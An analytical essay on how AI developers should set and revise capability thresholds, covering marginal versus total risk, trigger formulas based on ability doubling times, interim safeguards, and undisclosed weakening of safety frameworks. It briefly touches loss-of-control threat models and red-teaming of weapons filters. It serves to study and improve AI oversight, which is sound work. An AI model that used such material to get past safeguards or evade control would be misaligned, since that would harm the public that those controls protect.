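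A fixed baseline has problems too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that such a baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that some threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. A developer can address the second problem by updating its baseline for those changes while still leaving out newer AI models. Anthropic does part of this in its threshold for novel weapons, which gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline.

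European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe, so the baseline can only become stricter. By contrast, at least six AI companies had indicated by October 2025 that they considered competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. This could let them weaken their own safeguards if a rival's were weaker. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

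### When one developer's restraint changes little

The best reply is that a developer acting alone may not be able to lower the total risk. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Insurers don't face this problem, because an insurer that stops covering coastal houses reduces its own losses whatever its rivals do.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt one serious cyberattack a year, and eight of them use one developer's model. The developer blocks all eight. If six switch to an equally capable rival model and two give up, attempts fall by only 10%, from 20 a year to 18, even though the developer has stopped every attack that relied on its own model.

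How many groups of attackers switch to a rival's model depends on conditions that Williams and colleagues set out. The attackers must know about the rival's model and be able to move to it easily. Using both models together must also give them no extra advantage, a condition that often fails because models have different strengths. Finally, the developer must judge correctly that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected, but companies struggle to assess even their own models and safeguards.

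The reply is much weaker for other kinds of harm. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so weaker safeguards at a second company expose more people. Each developer also adds to the total risk of loss of control, so a pause by one developer lowers that total unless it makes competitors much more dangerous.

Even where the reply is correct, it shows only that one company can't solve the problem, not that the risk is acceptable. *marginal risk is bs* notes that with three to ten leading developers, one company's share of the risk might be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total chance of a catastrophe is 3% a year, that share is still between 0.3% and 1% a year. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers also factor in the risk they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the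 others to.

A developer therefore needs to estimate both marginal and total risk. Marginal risk helps it judge what a pause or a stronger safeguard would achieve. Total risk, measured against a fixed baseline, shows whether the overall danger is within a stated tolerance. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead while industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. But its policy doesn't set a level of total risk at which it would stop regardless of what competitors do.

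## A procedure for revising an AI threshold

The insurance and AI cases suggest seven steps for revising a capability threshold. Some are standard practice in at least one industry, while others are inferred from past failures and have little or no track record.

| Step | Sign that it is failing | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the tolerance separately from the threshold | The threshold moves and nobody can tell whether the accepted risk moved too | Established in insurance, aviation and nuclear power; an inference for AI |
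| 2. Name the events that force a review | Reviews start only when a launch is near | Partly established in AI |
| 3. Give the threshold an expiry date | The developer renews it without new evidence | Inference |
| 4. Apply interim safeguards during the review | The safeguards have no end condition, or the review never finishes | Established in insurance and AI |
| 5. Assess new models under the old and new wording | A model crosses only the old wording and the developer doesn't explain why | Established in insurance; an inference for AI |
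| 6. Classify and publish every change | Readers find changes that the announcement left out | Publication is established; classification is an inference |
| 7. Check the decision later | The developer never finds a mistake | Partly established in both |

### The tolerance and the events that force a review

Existing cyber thresholds show why the tolerance has to come first. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares those of three companies. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic never settled where its cyber threshold should be, and it dropped the category in February 2026.

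Anterola and colleagues propose translating such wordings into expected yearly harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. This is a good way to compare companies but a poor tolerance on its own, because a 1% chance of a $1 billion attack has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $10 million, even though only the $1 billion attack would be a catastrophe.

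Developers already name some events that require a new assessment of a model. Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has publicly analysed. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading developers, requires new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

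These rules mostly watch the developer's own models. Insurers' surprises usually came from elsewhere, so a fuller list would also include changes in the hazard and in the evidence:

- a test saturates
- attempted attacks fall outside the range that the threat model predicted
- an attack succeeds by a route that the threat model left out
- a safeguard turns out not to have been working
- the measured ability starts to double faster than the developer assumed.

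According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had already saturated.

A long list could keep a developer permanently under review. AIR Worldwide's *Model Change* (2010) addressed the same problem in insurance, asking when new information is "better enough" to justify a change. It advised against rushing to adopt preliminary findings, but said modellers should act quickly at "watershed moments". It didn't explain how to recognise such a moment at the time.

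Separating the decision to review a threshold from the decision to change it would help. A review takes fairly little work, so weak evidence can justify starting one. The threshold would change only if the review changed the estimated risk by more than a preset amount, such as 25%. If a developer's threat model contained 20 criminal groups, the threshold would change if the review found eight more, but not if it found only two.

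### How early the trigger has to be

A developer needs a trigger for starting work on new safeguards, set below the threshold on the same measure of ability. If it waits until a model reaches the threshold, the safeguards will be ready too late.

Suppose the ability doubles every d months, and detection, decision and implementation together take L months. During that time the ability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). To have safeguards ready when the ability reaches the level of concern, the developer must set

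trigger = level of concern × 2^(−L/d)

The table applies this to the older and more recent paces of METR's time horizons.

| Lag | Trigger if ability doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% of the level of concern | 56% |
| 6 months | 55% | 32% |
| 12 months | 30% | 10% |

If the level of concern is a 40-hour time horizon and the lag is six months, the trigger has to fall from 22 hours to about 13 when progress speeds up. A developer that leaves its trigger at 22 hours, 55% of the level of concern, has about three months to prepare instead of six.

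The lag has to include the wait for the next test. If a developer needs six months to respond and tests every six months, the full lag is up to 12 months, because a model could cross the trigger just after a test. The trigger should then be 10%, not 32%. METR's additional rule about effective compute should shorten the wait when a company is scaling up quickly.

Several published proposals include early warnings. METR defines an early warning threshold as a score below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the hazardous level. This allows for measurement error but may not leave enough time to prepare for the next model. A developer should therefore calculate one threshold that allows for measurement error and another that leaves time to prepare, and use the lower one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies track "precursory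 capabilities", the component skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Anthropic says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research "may be sensible", but its July 2026 policy doesn't include any.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) comes closest to the formula. It suggests preparing safeguards according to forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold. Acting before the threshold is reached is therefore an accepted idea, but calculating the trigger from the lag is an inference.

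### When the trigger gives too little warning

The formula assumes steady growth, but some measures of ability don't grow steadily. Anterola and colleagues recommend a test in which a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed the whole attack in none of its ten attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, completed it in six of ten. A trigger set at a third of some worrying completion rate would have given no warning.

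The average number of steps completed rose more gradually, from 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview. Compounding may explain much of the difference. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete all 32 only 3% of the time, while one that succeeded 98% of the time would complete them all 52% of the time. Developers should therefore base the trigger on steps and keep full completions as a measure of how close the danger is.

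Anterola and colleagues would set their lowest threshold at any completion rate distinguishable from zero. They fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, because a tenfold larger budget improved results by up to 59%. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they also require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with their type of interval, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.3%, so one lucky run would still meet the threshold. If the lower end had to be at least 2%, a model would need two successes in ten.

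Shah and colleagues assume that general AI ability won't jump when inputs such as computing power grow gradually. They don't assume that progress will be steady over time, because AI could speed up its own development. The formula assumes both steady progress and no jumps. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 2.4 just after a model passed the trigger, six months' warning would shrink to four. Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its August 2026 assessment of misaligned AI.

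The level of concern may also be wrong. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that it will be hard to forecast the level at which each capability becomes critical for loss of control. If the danger starts at half the assumed level, the developer loses one doubling time, or 3.6 of its six months. It loses the same time if its test detects only half of the model's real ability.

Halving the trigger, from 32% to 16%, would cover an error of that size. If the developer adds enough such margins, the trigger may fall below the level that models already in use have reached. In that case, the developer can't count on any warning and should keep the safeguards in place permanently.

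### Expiry dates, automatic updates and judgement

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that governments require regular updates to thresholds based on cost and computing power. An expiry date would force regular updates to capability thresholds too. It makes sense to base the date on how fast ability grows. A threshold meant to last for two doublings of ability would expire after 14 months at the older pace and about seven at the recent one.

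The developer also has to decide what happens if the review isn't finished when the threshold expires. A stricter default, such as treating every new model as over the threshold until the review is complete, would give the developer a reason to finish on time. If the threshold lapsed instead, the developer could remove a limit by doing nothing, and if it carried on unchanged, the expiry date would only be a reminder.

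Even so, an expiry date only forces a decision, and that decision may be to renew yet again, as Congress has done with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. A developer should therefore have to publish a new estimate of the risk at the threshold with each renewal, even if the threshold doesn't change.

Some thresholds adjust automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessments of leading companies, covers AI systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks, so its threshold rises as the best systems improve. This is a sensible way to choose whom to audit but would be a bad way to limit danger, because a model that can help with a serious cyberattack is no safer once its rivals are more than a year ahead. The proposal says that any threshold written into rules must remain open to change.

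Automatic adjustment is better suited to the trigger, because the developer only has to put the latest doubling time into the formula. Estimates of the doubling time are noisy, so the trigger should fall automatically when progress seems to speed up, but rise only after a review.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that open-ended standards, which leave room for judgement, may be better than rules that specify in advance what information will trigger action. Nobody could have written a precise trigger for the fault that left Anthropic's biological filters switched off for its contractors. But the argument is about regulators and depends on their having up-to-date information. A developer judging its own product has that information, but it also has a reason to reach a convenient answer, as Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic shows.

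A developer can combine these methods by updating the trigger automatically, putting an expiry date on the threshold and its threat model, and using judgement for surprises. The tolerance should change only by a separate decision, preferably one that someone outside the company has to approve.

### Safeguards during the review, and an asymmetric rule

Interim safeguards are the best-established step in AI, where Anthropic and OpenAI have both activated safeguards as a precaution. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led project set very conservative reporting thresholds while it works out better ones. METR adds a deadline, under which a developer must halt frontier development if it can't confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its evaluation.

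A developer can also hold back a model, as Anthropic did in November 2026, or restrict who can use it. Such restrictions may need to be very tight. In an illustrative calculation for a model that can complete network attacks, Anterola and colleagues found that a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep expected harm below $1 billion a year. The exact figure means little because they chose many of the inputs themselves, but on their assumptions, halving exposure would be far from enough.

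Many people would go further and let weak evidence justify tightening a limit, but require strong evidence to loosen one. Raman and colleagues recommend erring on the side of safety when data are limited and accepting "good, not perfect" thresholds.

The relative costs often justify this. In the earlier example, $20 million of safeguards would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model was over the threshold, so they were worth adding once the chance of that exceeded 2%. A developer that starts with a 1% estimate should add the safeguards after seeing evidence just over twice as likely if the model is over the threshold as if it isn't. A developer that starts with a 10% estimate should remove them only after seeing evidence more than five times as likely if the model is below the threshold as if it is over. The costs alone produce this difference in the evidence required.

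If the same safeguards instead block medical research and security work worth $400 million a year, the break-even chance rises to 42%, and a developer that starts at 50% needs only weak evidence to remove them. Such losses are a concern for cyber thresholds because defenders use the same skills as attackers. Anterola and colleagues cite a system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Defenders can fix such flaws if they find them before attackers do.

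False alarms are another drawback. If a developer adds the $20 million safeguards whenever there is a 5% chance that it needs them, 19 of every 20 alarms will be false. The 20 alarms cost $400 million and prevent $1 billion of harm, so the policy is sound. But staff and governments may start ignoring alarms before a real one occurs. The developer can reduce this danger by announcing the expected rate of false alarms in advance.

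An asymmetric rule can also tighten limits by accident. Suppose the hazard never changes, but each review produces an independent estimate of it with some random error. The developer tightens its limit if the estimate is more than one standard error too high, and loosens it only if the estimate is more than two standard errors too low. It will tighten the limit after about 16% of reviews and loosen it after about 2%. After 20 reviews, it will typically have tightened the limit three times and probably never have loosened it.

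The way to avoid this is to weigh evidence of higher and lower risk equally when estimating the risk, and to apply the asymmetry only to temporary action. Weak evidence would be enough to add interim safeguards immediately, but removing safeguards would have to wait for the review. The review would then set them at the level that all the evidence supports, whether higher or lower. If the review ran late, the safeguards would stay and the board would have to deal with the delay.

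### Comparing wordings and publishing every change

Just as insurers run two catastrophe models on the same policies, developers should apply both the old and new thresholds to a fixed set of existing AI models, plus each new one, at least until the new threshold first expires. Guy Carpenter advises insurers to carefully scrutinize large changes in a catastrophe model's estimated losses from frequent events, because insurers already have plenty of evidence about those events. Similarly, if a new wording changes the result for an AI model that thousands of people have used for a year, the developer should be able to point to something it learned from that use.

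A company's announcement alone is a poor guide to what has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of AI companies' frameworks. Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. For 64% of the material changes in those eight, a reader of the explanation couldn't tell which commitment had changed and in which direction. In some of these cases the company mentioned the general subject, but for 30% of the material changes it gave no hint.

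The direction of the changes is also worrying. Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies did not clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind replaced "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with "from historical rates" in its threshold for AI research, while announcing that it had sharpened its thresholds.

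Zhu used AI models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models disagreed mainly about whether a vague mention counted as an announcement, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. The study doesn't show that companies hid anything on purpose. The people who write announcements may describe only the changes they care about.

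Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text also helps, though it doesn't distinguish important edits from trivial ones. For one small Anthropic revision, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries did not clearly identify two of them. Anthropic published no marked-up copy for its February 2026 rewrite, the largest of its revisions in the study, and its explanation did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

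For a threshold, the list should also label each change as one of the five kinds of revision. Readers could then check that label against the results under both wordings.

### Checking the decision later

When a developer records what it expects from a decision, it should also set a date to check those expectations. Anthropic has part of such a system. Its risk reports must discuss decisions to use certain models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given new information.

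Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* uses a stricter method for the company's safety goals, keeping the original wording and target date of each completed goal. In February 2026, Anthropic planned to develop an internal method of getting past its filters for chemical and biological weapons that would find at least as much as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reported completing the work on 6 October. Anthropic assessed its own success, but it couldn't quietly replace the test with an easier one.

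A threshold decision should have a similar record, including the expected lag, the doubling time and the number of attempted attacks, each with a range. If a developer makes 20 forecasts with 80% ranges, about four of the outcomes should fall outside them. If none did, that would suggest the ranges were too wide or the scoring too lenient.

### A worked revision

A hypothetical developer accepts a 1% yearly chance that its models enable a cyberattack doing more than $1 billion of damage. It measures hacking ability by time horizon and assumes that an attack's chance of success is proportional to that horizon. It takes six months to respond to a new threat. Investigators have now found more criminal groups, each of which would attempt one attack a year, and recent tests show faster progress.

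| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 1% a year, over $1 billion | Unchanged |
| Criminal groups | 20 | 28 |
| Success rate per attempt at which the risk reaches 1% | 0.05% | 0.036% |
| Threshold | 40 hours | 29 hours |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| Trigger | 22 hours | 9 hours |

The developer classifies the revision as a new estimate, then applies the old and revised thresholds to its previous model, its current model and a forecast of its next one.

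| Model | Time horizon | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | 5 hours | Below the trigger | Below the trigger |
| Current | 12 hours | Below the trigger | Past the trigger |
| Next (forecast) | 30 hours | Past the trigger | Over the threshold |

The current model would have caused no concern under the old version, but under the new one the developer is already late. The developer needs six months to prepare, and at the recent pace its models will reach 29 hours in about four and a half.

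The developer introduces identity checks as an interim safeguard and expects them to keep out eight of the 28 groups. With 20 groups left, the risk stays within the tolerance up to 40 hours, which gives the developer just over six months. That leaves almost no room for error, so the developer hires outside testers to try to get past the checks and won't release the next model if they succeed too often.

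The developer publishes both tables, a marked-up copy of the policy, and a list of changes. The new threshold expires after seven months, or about two doublings. If the review isn't complete by then, the developer treats every new model as over the threshold.

It also records two forecasts to check in six months. It expects to detect between 8 and 20 attempts to use its models for a serious attack, including any that the identity checks block. It expects its best model to have a time horizon of about 38 hours, compared with 22 hours if the old doubling time was right. A result near 22 hours would be a reason to consider raising the trigger again, but it wouldn't show that lowering the trigger had been a mistake.
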